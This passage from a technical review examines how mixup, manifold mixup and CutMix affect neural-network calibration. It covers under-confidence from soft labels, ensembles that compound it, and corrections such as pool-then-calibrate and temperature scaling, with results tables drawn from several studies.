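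Full mixup improved accuracy by 3.6 points on CIFAR-100, while mixed labels alone gained 1.5 and mixed images alone gained 0.2. On CIFAR-10, the combination also gained more than the sum of its parts. Most of mixup's accuracy benefit therefore seems to need both mixed images and mixed labels, and restoring one-hot labels to avoid under-confidence while keeping the blended images gives up most of that benefit. This doesn't apply to image-blending methods such as AugMix, which blends altered copies of a single picture and so has no second label to mix in.

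The most likely cause of Mixup-DT's poor accuracy is a mismatch between its reduced-contrast training images and the full-contrast test images. The labels probably have little to do with it, since Mixup-TO has the same labels on average and loses much less accuracy. Reducing the contrast of every image by the same factor also doesn't destroy any information.

### Why one study credits soft labels and the other blames them

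Thulasidasan and colleagues concluded that soft labels improve calibration, while Wang and colleagues concluded that they harm it. Both groups agree that soft labels lower confidence. Their conclusions about calibration differ because Thulasidasan's group measured the ECE of the network as trained, while Wang's group measured it after temperature scaling.

An invented example shows how the ranking can reverse. Take a problem with two classes, where half the test pictures are easy and half are hard. Two networks are both right on 98% of the easy pictures and 73% of the hard ones, but one learned from one-hot labels and the other from soft labels:

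| | Easy pictures | Hard pictures | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of both networks | 0.98 | 0.73 | |
| Confidence, one-hot labels | 0.9997 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| The same after scaling, T = 2 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Confidence, soft labels | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| The same after scaling, T = 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.07 |

Before temperature scaling, the soft-label network is slightly better calibrated. The one-hot network is over-confident on all pictures, but its logit margins, 8 for easy pictures and 2 for hard ones, are in the right proportion, so dividing both by 2 corrects them. The soft-label network is under-confident on easy pictures and over-confident on hard ones. A single temperature moves both confidences in the same direction, so correcting one makes the other worse.

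Wang and colleagues say that soft labels leave less room for improvement after training. The gradient pₖ − qₖ suggests a possible reason. With a target of 0.775 for the true class and 0.025 for each of the other nine, the gradient reverses once the margin passes log(0.775/0.025), or about 3.4. Easy images reach that margin early and stop there, so harder ones catch up. With a one-hot target, an easy image's margin can keep growing and stay ahead, so the final margins contain more information about which predictions are likely to be right.

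Full mixup did worse than standard training on average, but it had a lower calibrated ECE than Mixup-TO on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even though its labels are just as soft. A plausible reason is that the blended image partly indicates how soft its label will be, so the network doesn't have to learn the same moderate confidence for every image.

The calibrated ECE matters more to users who have labeled held-out images and will fit a temperature anyway. If users use the network's probabilities without adjusting them, the raw ECE matters more, and soft labels may well help a network that would otherwise be very over-confident.

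### Could unrealistic images be to blame?

*Beyond One-Hot Labels* (Luo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes mixup's calibration failures mainly to how the blended images look. Two overlaid photographs resemble nothing in the test set, so what the network learns about confidence from them may not carry over to real pictures. The paper's premise that mixup doesn't improve calibration is too strong, given how much mixup helped very over-confident networks, but its explanation could still be right for the cases where mixup fails.

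The researchers' alternative uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. They start from the same noise each time and request a mixture of two classes in varying proportions, which gives a series of complete objects that change gradually from one class to the other. The requested proportion is an unreliable label because a picture requested as 60% cat may look entirely like a cat, so they relabel the pictures with the help of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. They also replace cross-entropy with a squared-error loss.

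Luo and colleagues report better calibration than competing methods. But their method changes the images, the labels and the loss together, so this result doesn't show that the realistic images caused the improvement.

Results from the four variants are evidence against unrealistic images being the main cause of low confidence. Confidence falls with Mixup-TO even though it uses only real photographs, and it stays higher with Mixup-IO, which uses the same unrealistic blends as ordinary mixup. The images may still affect how under-confident the network becomes, because its confidence on clean photographs depends partly on how it extrapolates from blends, and more realistic blends might make that extrapolation easier.

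*Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) attributes the problem to the pairing of mixed images with mixed labels. It proves that for any two classes, some blends fall outside the region of valid images that their sources came from. Such a blend may fall among images of a different class or belong to no class, and the paper calls its mixed label noisy when the label disagrees with the blend's true class. This is close to the manifold intrusion argument, and it implies that the problem comes from particular pairs of images rather than from soft labels in general.

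### Manifold mixup

Manifold mixup softens labels in the same way as ordinary mixup but blends the activations of a hidden layer. If soft labels are what lowers confidence, it should cause under-confidence too. Thulasidasan and colleagues compared the two methods in 2019 on PreActResNets, a variant of the ResNet that applies normalization before each convolution instead of after it. These are the ECEs from their supplementary material:

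| Dataset | Layers | Mixup, 200 epochs | Manifold mixup, 200 epochs | Manifold mixup, 2,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18 | 0.02 | 0.047 | 0.077 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 | 0.047 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 34 | 0.03 | 0.187 | 0.03 |

On CIFAR-100, manifold mixup was far worse calibrated than mixup after 200 epochs and about as good after 2,000. Its ECE at 200 epochs was 0.22, but ECE doesn't distinguish under-confidence from over-confidence. That network classified 74.8% of the test pictures correctly, so its mean confidence was about 0.53 if it was under-confident throughout, or about 0.97 if it was over-confident throughout. The lower value is more plausible, because standard training of an 18-layer network gave an ECE of only 0.049 in the same paper, and softer labels are unlikely to have quadrupled its over-confidence. This inference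 relies on how soft labels usually behave, and the table alone can't confirm it.

Some of the CIFAR-10 results do show under-confidence, because the networks make so few mistakes. After 2,000 epochs the 18-layer network was right on 97.1% of the test pictures and had an ECE of 7.7%. Over-confidence can account for at most 2.9 of those points, which is the network's error rate, so at least 4.8 are under-confidence. The same calculation gives larger minimums for the more recent figures from Hu and colleagues. Their 18-layer network was right on 95.8% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures at every strength of manifold mixup they tried. At least 9.7 of its 13.9 points of ECE were under-confidence at α = 0.4, and at least 13.2 of its 17.4 points at α = 2. They also tested NoisyMix, which adds noise to manifold mixup and trains the network to give stable predictions. It had an accuracy of 95.6% and an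 ECE of 20.2%, of which at least 15.8 points were under-confidence.

CIFAR-100 networks make too many mistakes for this method to work, so a plot is needed to show whether they are over-confident or under-confident. In *Co-Mixup*'s plots of accuracy against confidence for CIFAR-100, the standard network was over-confident, while networks trained with existing mixing methods, including manifold mixup, tended to be under-confident. Manifold mixup had an ECE of 13.1% there, lower than ordinary mixup but far higher than standard training.

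Manifold mixup doesn't always raise the ECE on CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues' small wide ResNet had an ECE of 11.7% with standard training and 8.4% with manifold mixup. The 8.4% could reflect mild under-confidence or what remains of the original over-confidence. None of these three studies repeated the hard-label test with blended activations, so the role of soft labels in manifold mixup is an inference from the experiments on ordinary mixup.

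### How CutMix sets its labels

CutMix makes a useful comparison because it mixes labels without blending any pixels. Yun and colleagues draw λ uniformly between 0 and 1 and cut a rectangle whose width and height are √(1 − λ) times those of the image. With λ = 0.75, the patch on a 32 by 32 image measures 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of the area. The patch's center can be anywhere in the image, so it often extends past the edge. The procedure cuts off the overhang and recomputes λ from the remaining area.

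Because of this trimming, the pasted patch covers about 32% of the picture on average, instead of 50%. The larger of the two shares averages about 0.72, close to mixup's 0.75 at α = 1. The two methods' labels are therefore about equally soft, so if softness alone determined confidence, CutMix should lower confidence about as much as mixup does.

Area is only a rough guide to what a picture shows. If the patch is a piece of sky from a photograph of a bird, the bird still gets a share of the label. If a small patch covers the dog's head, the dog still gets most of the label.

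Yun and colleagues varied the label rule for a 200-layer PyramidNet on CIFAR-100. The error was 16.45% with standard training and 14.47% with CutMix. When each mixed image had the one-hot label of the picture with the larger area, the error was 15.89%, less than a third of CutMix's full improvement. When both classes were given 0.5 regardless of area, it was 15.17%. Mixed labels thus matter for accuracy in CutMix, as they do in mixup, but this experiment didn't measure calibration.

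### Is CutMix under-confident?

The original CutMix paper concludes that mixup makes over-confidence worse and that CutMix greatly reduces it, which seems to contradict the mixup literature. The paper tested whether a network trained on CIFAR-100 was less confident on foreign images, such as other photographs or random noise, than on CIFAR-100 test pictures. The score was the probability that a CIFAR-100 picture gets higher confidence than a foreign image. It averaged 87% for standard training, 49% for mixup and 94% for CutMix.

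This score depends only on how the confidences rank, not on how they compare with accuracy. A network could score badly because it is too confident about noise or because it is not confident enough about real pictures, and in the second case it might also be under-confident on its own test set. Results for mixup also differ between studies. With Gaussian noise as the foreign images, mixup lowered the score from 91% to 23% in Yun and colleagues' test but raised it from 73% to 96% in Thulasidasan and colleagues' test, which used weaker mixing and another dataset. Neither result is evidence about the reliability diagram of a CutMix network.

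Chun, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, did measure the ECE, for the same PyramidNet on CIFAR-100. They trained it with and without added label smoothing. Their comparison includes Cutout, which blanks out a square of the picture and leaves the label alone:

| Training recipe | ECE | ECE with label smoothing added |
|---|---|---|
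| Standard training | 8.0% | 2.5% |
| Cutout | 7.7% | 4.2% |
| Mixup | 7.9% | 15.2% |
| CutMix | 4.9% | 7.9% |

Label smoothing improved calibration for the two recipes with one-hot labels and worsened it for the two with mixed labels. Chun and colleagues explain that mixing labels already lowers confidence, and adding label smoothing makes it too low. By this explanation, CutMix combined with label smoothing is under-confident, but CutMix alone could be either over-confident or under-confident.

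The size of the changes suggests that mixup alone left the network under-confident, assuming each network's error has the same sign at all levels of confidence. If mixup alone had left it over-confident by 7.9 points, smoothing would have had to shift the gap between confidence and accuracy by 23 points to leave it under-confident by 15.2. That is unlikely, because smoothing lowers the true class's label by only about 10 points at the usual setting of ε = 0.1. If the network was already under-confident, a shift of 7 points is enough. For CutMix, the two possible shifts are 13 and 3 points, so under-confidence is again more likely, but the evidence is much weaker.

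The best direct evidence is from *Co-Mixup*, whose plots include CutMix among the methods that tended toward under-confidence on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The ECEs for all three datasets in that paper are:

| Dataset | Standard training | Mixup | Manifold mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.1% | 5.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 4.5% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 12.0% |
| ImageNet | 5.9% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

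CutMix had by far the smallest error of the three mixing methods on CIFAR-100 and the largest on Tiny-ImageNet, even though its labels followed the same rule. So the softness of the labels doesn't determine how far confidence falls, and the ranking of the methods varies by dataset. On ImageNet, all three methods had a lower ECE than standard training, but CutMix reduced it least. The simplest explanation is that some of the original over-confidence remained, although an overshoot into mild under-confidence would give the same ECE.

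Newer work confirms that CutMix networks can be poorly calibrated. *OA-CutMix* (2026) attributes this to the area-based label and replaces it with one meant to reflect what the mixed picture shows. CutMix had an average ECE of 9.08% for ResNets. For DeiT models, which are transformers rather than convolutional networks, it averaged 8.75% over six tests, and one version of the new method reduced this to 3.27%. The improvement suggests that inaccurate labels are part of the problem. But ECE is unsigned, so these results don't show whether CutMix made the transformers under-confident or left them over-confident.

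## Experiments on averaging several networks

An ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks, usually copies of one design trained from different random starting weights. The average tends to be more accurate than the individual networks. However, it is often less well calibrated when the networks are trained with mixup, because averaging further lowers confidence that soft labels have already lowered. Many researchers had expected ensembles to improve calibration as well as accuracy.

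### Why averaging lowers confidence

When an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, its confidence can never exceed the average of their confidences, because no member assigns the winning class more than its own largest probability. The two are equal only when every member assigns its largest probability to the same class. For example, suppose two networks classify a picture as a cat with confidence 0.9, while a third classifies it as a dog with confidence 0.8 and assigns "cat" 0.2. The ensemble predicts "cat" with confidence 0.67, while the members' average confidence is 0.87.

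Averaging also outvotes some individual mistakes, so accuracy usually rises. Both changes push the points on a reliability diagram upward. If "gap" means accuracy minus mean confidence over the whole test set, then

ensemble gap = average member gap + gain in accuracy + loss of confidence

Averaging the networks' predictions never raises confidence above their mean confidence, and it rarely lowers accuracy below their mean accuracy. It therefore tends to increase the gap, defined as accuracy minus confidence. If the networks are over-confident, the gap starts negative and moves toward zero, but if they are under-confident, it starts positive and widens.

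Rahaman and Thiery prove a related result for problems with two classes. Let p be the predicted probability of the first class, and let Y be 1 if the picture belongs to that class and 0 if it doesn't. Their deviation-from-calibration score is

DC(p) = E[(Y − p)² − p(1 − p)]

The first term is the squared error of the prediction, and the second is the squared error it would have on average if p were the true probability. The score is 0 for a calibrated classifier, positive for an over-confident one and negative for an under-confident one. For members with weights ωᵢ that add up to 1,

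DC(Σᵢ ωᵢpᵢ) = Σᵢ ωᵢ DC(pᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ ωᵢωⱼ E[(pᵢ − pⱼ)²]

The subtracted term is positive whenever members disagree. If two equally weighted members give a picture probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, each product of weights is 1/4 and the pair counts twice in the double sum, so the score falls by 2 × 1/4 × 0.2² = 0.02. For example, if the true probability is 0.8, the members score 0.08 and −0.04, which average 0.02, and the ensemble's prediction of 0.8 scores 0.

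In this example, both members prefer the same class, so the ensemble's confidence equals the average of theirs. The score still falls because it is affected by any difference between the members' probabilities, whereas mean confidence falls only when the members prefer different classes. The score is therefore not interchangeable with the gap on a reliability diagram.

The identity also indicates how the effect should grow with the number of members. With K equally weighted members that differ from each other by similar amounts, the subtracted term is proportional to 1 − 1/K. Four members produce 75% of the largest possible drop, eight produce 88% and fifteen produce 93%. Rahaman and Thiery measured the ECE of ensembles of different sizes, trained with mixup on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images:

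| Networks averaged | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.31% | 0.464 |
| 4 | 12.37% | 0.440 |
| 8 | 13.44% | 0.435 |
| 15 | 13.87% | 0.432 |

The ECE rises by 5.1, 6.1 and 6.6 points, close to the predicted proportions, even though the identity concerns a different score and only two classes. Most of the increase has occurred by the time four networks are averaged. The Brier score improves throughout, so someone who looked only at that measure would miss the rise in ECE.

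### Three kinds of ensemble with mixup

Wen and colleagues tested the combination on the full CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 training sets with a large network, Wide ResNet 28-10. They used three kinds of ensemble:

- A deep ensemble is a set of separately trained networks, here four.
- BatchEnsemble also has four members, but they share most of their weights. Each member rescales the shared weights with a few numbers of its own, which saves memory.
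- Monte Carlo dropout uses one network and averages 20 predictions, with different units randomly switched off each time.

They set α to 1, the value that gave the best accuracy. Mixup then raised both accuracy and ECE for every kind of ensemble on both datasets. Their figures for two of the three are:

| Ensemble | Dataset | Accuracy, no mixup | Accuracy, mixup | ECE, no mixup | ECE, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
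| BatchEnsemble | CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 97.0% | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| BatchEnsemble | CIFAR-100 | 81.9% | 83.1% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| Deep ensemble | CIFAR-10 | 96.7% | 97.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| Deep ensemble | CIFAR-100 | 82.7% | 83.9% | 2.1% | 9.4% |

Wen and colleagues' reliability diagram for CIFAR-100 shows a single network and a BatchEnsemble, each trained with and without mixup. Only the two models trained with mixup are under-confident, and the BatchEnsemble is more under-confident than the single network. They call this compounding under-confidence.

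The proposed explanation is that mixup's soft labels and ensembling both correct overconfidence, and together they correct it too much. A single network's predictions don't account for uncertainty about its weights, so soft labels can usefully lower its confidence. An ensemble already accounts for that uncertainty through disagreement among its members, and soft labels then lower confidence more than necessary. Label smoothing fits this explanation because it also worsened the calibration of all three kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10, especially when the smoothing constant was 0.2 or more.

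The effect almost disappeared on ImageNet. Mixup raised the accuracy of a BatchEnsemble of 50-layer ResNets from 77.0% to 77.5% and its ECE from 2.0% to 2.1%. That increase in ECE is too small to count as evidence of harm.

Rahaman and Thiery found the same pattern when the averaged predictions came from a single training run. They tested Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG, which samples many sets of weights from around the end of training. With mixup on the full CIFAR-100 training set, averaging 20 predictions raised the ECE from 4.9% to 9.1% for dropout and from 3.3% to 5.5% for SWAG.

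### A replication at five mixing strengths

The early experiments left open whether weaker mixing would avoid the problem. Wu and Williamson (2024), in *Posterior Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks using Data Augmentation*, compared single networks with ensembles of four, both without mixup and at four values of α. Besides the two CIFAR datasets they used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grayscale pictures of clothing. In each cell below, the first ECE is for one network and the second is for four:

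| Mixing strength α | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| no mixup | 2.0% → 0.8% | 4.8% → 3.1% | 2.9% → 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.8% → 1.9% | 3.3% → 7.4% | 1.8% → 0.8% |
| 0.4 | 2.7% → 3.9% | 5.1% → 9.4% | 1.4% → 0.5% |
| 1 | 5.4% → 6.6% | 7.6% → 12.2% | 0.8% → 1.6% |
| 2 | 8.6% → 9.7% | 8.5% → 13.3% | 1.5% → 2.5% |

Averaging improved calibration on all three datasets without mixup, but with mixup it made calibration worse on both CIFAR datasets, even at α = 0.1, which had given single networks their lowest ECE. On Fashion-MNIST, averaging still helped at α = 0.1 and 0.4, probably because weak mixing left those networks somewhat over-confident and averaging could correct that. It began to hurt at α = 1.

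Averaging raises ECE by a similar amount at every mixing strength. For α from 0.1 to 2, it adds between 1.1 and 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and between 4.1 and 4.8 on CIFAR-100. "Compounding" may therefore be too strong a word. At α = 2 on CIFAR-10, the single networks already had an ECE of 8.6 points, and averaging raised it to 9.7.

Much of the 4.6-point increase comes from better accuracy. At α = 1 on CIFAR-100, averaging four networks classified 85.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 82.6% for one network. If the networks were under-confident throughout, the gain in accuracy accounts for 2.6 points of the increase, and a fall in confidence accounts for the other 2.0.

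### Augmentation that leaves labels intact

More varied training images could conceivably cause the under-confidence by themselves. AugMix offers a way to test this because it blends altered copies of one image and keeps that image's label.

Wen and colleagues trained a BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-10 with AugMix and measured an ECE of 1.02%, compared with 1.8% for ordinary augmentation. Adding mixup to AugMix raised the ECE to 1.71%, and replacing mixup with a version that adjusts to each class lowered it to 0.45%. Accuracy stayed between 97.4% and 97.5% in all three AugMix setups. Their reliability diagrams show under-confidence when AugMix is combined with mixup, but not when AugMix is used alone.

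The contrast supports soft labels as the cause, but it is less clear for deep ensembles. A deep ensemble trained with AugMix alone had an ECE of 0.59% on CIFAR-10 but 5.13% on CIFAR-100, compared with 2.1% on CIFAR-100 with ordinary augmentation. An augmentation that keeps one-hot labels can still make each network less over-confident, and averaging may then make the ensemble under-confident. We can't tell from the ECE whether that happened here.

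### Mixing only the over-confident classes

The class-adjusted version, CAMixup (confidence-adjusted mixup), is Wen and colleagues' own remedy. After each pass through the training data, they measure the accuracy and mean confidence of every class on 2,500 held-out images. In the next pass, they switch mixup off for classes whose accuracy exceeds their confidence and apply it to the rest.

On CIFAR-10, this method applied mixup to hard classes such as cats and dogs in more than 80% of the 250 training passes, and to easy ones such as cars and ships in fewer than 10%. For BatchEnsemble, the ECE fell from 6.4% with ordinary mixup to 1.2% on CIFAR-10, and from 9.7% to 2.3% on CIFAR-100. Both are lower than the ECE without mixup, and accuracy fell by no more than 0.1 points.

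Deep ensembles improved less. With CAMixup their ECE was 1.92% on CIFAR-10 and 5.22% on CIFAR-100, still more than twice what it was without mixup. Wen and colleagues list this as an unsolved limitation. They also note that CAMixup treats every image in a class the same way, although some cat images are easy to recognize. They tried mixing only the images that a network repeatedly classified correctly and then misclassified during training, which mostly helped on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100.

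Wu and Williamson tested CAMixup with Monte Carlo dropout and got a less favorable result. At α = 2 on CIFAR-100, it cut the ECE from 10.7% to 2.1%, but accuracy fell from 81.8% to 80.2%. This was slightly below the 80.8% that dropout achieved without mixup, so the accuracy gain that is the usual reason for using mixup was lost. They also point out that all ensemble members have to train at the same time, because the rule depends on the current confidence of the whole ensemble.

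Their alternative, MixupMP, trains each network on unmixed and mixed images together and weights the two parts of the loss. The members can train separately. With equal weights and α = 2, four networks had these results:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmixed only | 96.8% | 0.8% | 83.3% | 3.1% |
| Mixed only | 97.6% | 9.7% | 84.5% | 13.3% |
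| Both | 97.8% | 1.7% | 86.0% | 5.5% |

Adding clean images removed most of the under-confidence and also increased accuracy. This fits the idea that strong mixing causes under-confidence partly because the network has to extrapolate its confidence to clean images. But calibration was still worse than without mixup.

### Why calibrating each member first fails

Fitting a temperature to each under-confident member and then averaging their predictions does not fix the ensemble's calibration, because an average of calibrated networks is usually under-confident.

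Suppose two networks classify pictures as cats or dogs, always with confidence 0.8. They agree on three quarters of the pictures and are right on 90% of those. On the remaining quarter, one predicts cat and the other dog, and each is right half the time. Each network's accuracy is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, so both are perfectly calibrated. On the pictures where they agree, their average has a confidence of 0.8 but an accuracy of 0.9. The average is under-confident there because agreement between two partly independent networks is extra evidence that the prediction is right, and averaging their confidences doesn't take it into account.

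Rahaman and Thiery showed the same thing with real networks, trained without mixup on all of CIFAR-100:

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 70.8% | 9.8% |
| Average of unscaled networks | 78.4% | 5.9% |
| One network after temperature scaling | 70.8% | 2.1% |
| Average of scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% |
| Average, then one temperature | 78.4% | 3.4% |

Averaging the well-calibrated networks gave the worst ECE in the table. The ensemble was 7.6 percentage points more accurate than its members, so its accuracy would have been well above its confidence even if averaging had left confidence unchanged. Any method that brings the individual networks close to calibration can therefore produce an under-confident ensemble, even without mixup.

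### Averaging first and fitting one temperature after

The last row of the table shows the remedy that Rahaman and Thiery recommend, which they call pool-then-calibrate. It averages the members' probabilities, then applies temperature scaling by raising each average to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaling so that they add up to 1. If the averages are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 squares them, giving 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 after rescaling.

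For the two invented networks, a temperature of 0.63 raises the confidence of 0.8 to 0.9 and leaves the ties at 0.5, which calibrates the ensemble exactly. In all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, the best temperature was below 1, as expected for under-confident averages.

With 30 networks trained with mixup on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, pool-then-calibrate reduced the ECE from 13.9% to 3.3%. Another table in the same paper gives 4.9% for what appears to be the same setup. The temperature came from only 50 held-out images, and the ECE varied with the choice of those images, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points in one table and 2.9 in the other. The exact figure is thus uncertain, but the improvement is much larger than the noise. Other small training sets gave similar results:

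| Training data | One network | Average | Average, then one temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 images | 5.4% | 17.8% | 2.1% |
| Imagenette, 1,000 images | 14.5% | 18.2% | 3.5% |
| Retinal photographs, 5,000 images | 3.0% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Handwritten digits, 500 images | 6.4% | 8.4% | 2.1% |

Fitting the temperature on the training images didn't work, so the method needs some labeled images that the networks haven't seen. Taking the median of the networks' probabilities, or dropping outliers before averaging, didn't consistently help.

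One shared temperature can also be applied to every member before averaging, as long as it is fitted to minimize the loss of the average. This leaves each member slightly over-confident, and averaging cancels the excess. Rahaman and Thiery found that this worked about as well as pool-then-calibrate, as did Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*.

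Fredsgaard and Schmidt also compared the two orders without mixup. An ensemble of four small wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 had an ECE of 0.9% without scaling, 1.3% when each network had its own temperature, and 0.5% when they shared one. But for eight networks that classify news articles, a shared temperature left the ECE unchanged at 2.1%, while separate temperatures doubled it to 4.2%. On a small dataset of graphs, both kinds of scaling made calibration worse, separate temperatures more than a shared one.

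The correction also depends on the data used to fit it. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) describes an ensemble of text classifiers, each temperature-scaled before averaging. The averaged predictions needed a second temperature, which was below 1 for text like the training data but above 1 for text from an outside collection. Fitting that temperature on the first kind of text would have worsened the ensemble's over-confidence on the second.

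A single temperature also can't correct an ensemble that is under-confident on familiar inputs and over-confident on unfamiliar ones. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by fitting two numbers, a temperature for the members' logits and a factor that scales the members' differences from their average logits. Increasing the differences lowers confidence mainly where the members disagree, and a temperature below 1 can raise it where they agree. On text classification, this reduced cross-entropy by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods. Mixup ensembles might also benefit, since soft labels lower every member's confidence even on pictures that all of them classify correctly.

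## Whether the error can be corrected

Under-confidence may be mostly an error of scale. If mixup makes all of a network's logit margins too small by the same factor, dividing the logits by a suitable temperature below 1 corrects every confidence without changing any predicted class. The error would then be harmless, because anyone with some labeled held-out images could remove it after training.

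The invented network with an ECE of 0.145 shows how well this can work. Suppose it chooses between two classes and every image in a group has the group's mean confidence. A temperature of 0.42 then multiplies each margin by about 2.4:

| Confidence | Confidence at T = 0.42 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 0.999 | 1.00 |

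The ECE falls to 0.011. Most of the remaining error comes from the lowest group, whose margin would have to grow more than fourfold for its confidence to match its accuracy. A factor of 2.2 to 2.5 is enough for the next three groups, and a single temperature can't produce both increases.

Trained networks give a similar picture. These are the average ECEs of the four ResNets that Wang and colleagues trained on each dataset, before and after temperature scaling:

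| Dataset | Standard training | After scaling | Mixup, α = 1 | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.5% | 0.76% | 13.8% | 1.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6% | 0.73% | 11.3% | 0.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.8% | 2.51% | 8.9% | 2.61% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 21.5% | 1.31% | 6.3% | 1.85% |

Temperature scaling removed more than nine tenths of the mixup networks' calibration error on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and about seven tenths on the other two datasets. Wang and colleagues tried eight values of the mixing strength α on a 110-layer ResNet, but even the best one left the ECE well above its value after temperature scaling.

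Fitting the temperature is easy. Rahaman and Thiery tried 100 values between 0.01 and 10 and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on held-out images. More flexible corrections, which rescale each class separately or recombine all the logits, had no significant advantage when data were scarce and overfitted the few held-out images.

The main drawback of the correction is that it requires held-out images. Training images cannot replace them, and Rahaman and Thiery had no success even when they first blended the training images with mixup.

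### A correction that needs no held-out images

Carratino and colleagues derived a correction from the mixing distribution instead. Since mixup in effect shrinks training pictures and labels toward their averages, x̄ and ȳ, they argue that test pictures should go through the same shrinkage, and that the network's output then needs stretching back. Their prediction for a picture x is

pred(x) = ȳ(1 − 1/θ̄) + (1/θ̄) · f(θ̄x + (1 − θ̄)x̄)

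where f gives the network's logits and θ̄ is the average share of the dominant picture. The expression inside f lowers the picture's contrast in the way that mixup does on average. The rest of the formula reverses the shrinkage of the label, and comes from solving ỹ = ȳ + θ̄(y − ȳ) for y.

If all classes are equally common, ȳ has the same value for every class. The first term then adds the same constant to every logit, which does not change the softmax. The correction therefore reduces to dividing the logits by θ̄, which is temperature scaling with T = θ̄ and requires no fitting. This temperature is 0.88 at α = 0.25, 0.82 at α = 0.5 and 0.75 at α = 1.

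The reversal is exact for labels but not for logits. With ten classes and α = 1, the shrunk label gives the true class 0.775 and each of the others 0.025. Applying the formula to these probabilities would return the true class to exactly 1. Applying it to the corresponding logits raises the true class's margin over each other class from 3.4 to 4.6, which raises the confidence to only 0.92.

The lower contrast also affects the correction. In some simple networks, such as stacks of linear layers and ReLU units without bias terms, the logits are proportional to the input. If the training data are centered on zero, reducing the contrast then multiplies the logits by θ̄, and dividing by θ̄ restores their original values, so the correction does nothing. Networks used in practice rarely have this proportionality, but the size of the effect still depends on the network as well as on α.

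Carratino and colleagues tested the formula on a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet:

| Mixing strength α | Prediction | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Ordinary | 77.5% | 0.896 | 0.024 |
| 0.25 | Corrected | 77.6% | 0.882 | 0.029 |
| 0.5 | Ordinary | 77.7% | 0.948 | 0.071 |
| 0.5 | Corrected | 77.8% | 0.885 | 0.028 |

At α = 0.5 the correction removed more than half of the ECE. At α = 0.25 the ECE rose slightly, but the standard errors of the two values are 0.006 and 0.003, so the rise could be noise. A small real rise would still make sense, because the temperature depends only on α and the confidence of a weakly mixed network may already be about right. In that case, a temperature fitted on held-out images would stay near 1, whereas θ̄ is below 1 for any amount of mixing.

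On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a 34-layer ResNet generally had higher accuracy and lower ECE with the correction. Applying the same formula to networks from standard training always made them worse. Carratino and colleagues take this as evidence that the correction is specific to mixup. The rise in ECE is weak evidence, since sharpening the probabilities of any over-confident network will raise its ECE. The loss of accuracy is stronger evidence, because a change of temperature alone can't cause it.

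The correction requires only one extra line of code and the average training image. It suits a user who knows α but has no spare labeled images. A user with spare labeled images can instead fit a temperature to the network's actual error.

### Whether mixup leaves networks harder to calibrate

Wang and colleagues argue that mixup makes networks less "calibratable", meaning that more error remains after the best available correction, so the damage is not only one of scale. For each of their 48 combinations of dataset, network and mixing strength, they measured the ECE twice, once with a temperature fitted on held-out images and once with a temperature fitted on the test images. Mixup gave a higher ECE than standard training in about 82% of these comparisons.

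The temperature fitted on the test images couldn't be used in practice, but it is useful for diagnosis because it gives the lowest ECE that any single temperature can reach. Mixup usually had a worse ECE at this temperature too, so a badly fitted temperature doesn't explain the result. Some of the error must come from the relative sizes of the margins, as in the lowest group of the invented network.

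The effect was stronger in larger networks. Counting both measures, mixup beat standard training in 12 of 48 comparisons for the 18-layer and 50-layer ResNets, but in only 4 of 48 for the 110-layer and 152-layer ones.

There is one clear exception. On CIFAR-100 with α = 0.1, mixup had the lower error after temperature scaling for all four networks:

| ResNet layers | Standard training | Mixup, α = 0.1 | Mixup, α = 1 |
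|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2.56% | 1.76% | 1.25% |
| 50 | 2.41% | 1.87% | 2.66% |
| 110 | 2.64% | 1.37% | 3.02% |
| 152 | 2.42% | 1.67% | 3.52% |

Many of the gaps are also small. With the temperature fitted on held-out images, mixup had the higher ECE in 39 of the 48 combinations, but the difference was less than half a percentage point in 30 of those and more than a full point in only one. The largest difference in either direction, 1.34 points, favored mixup and came from the 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 at α = 0.5.

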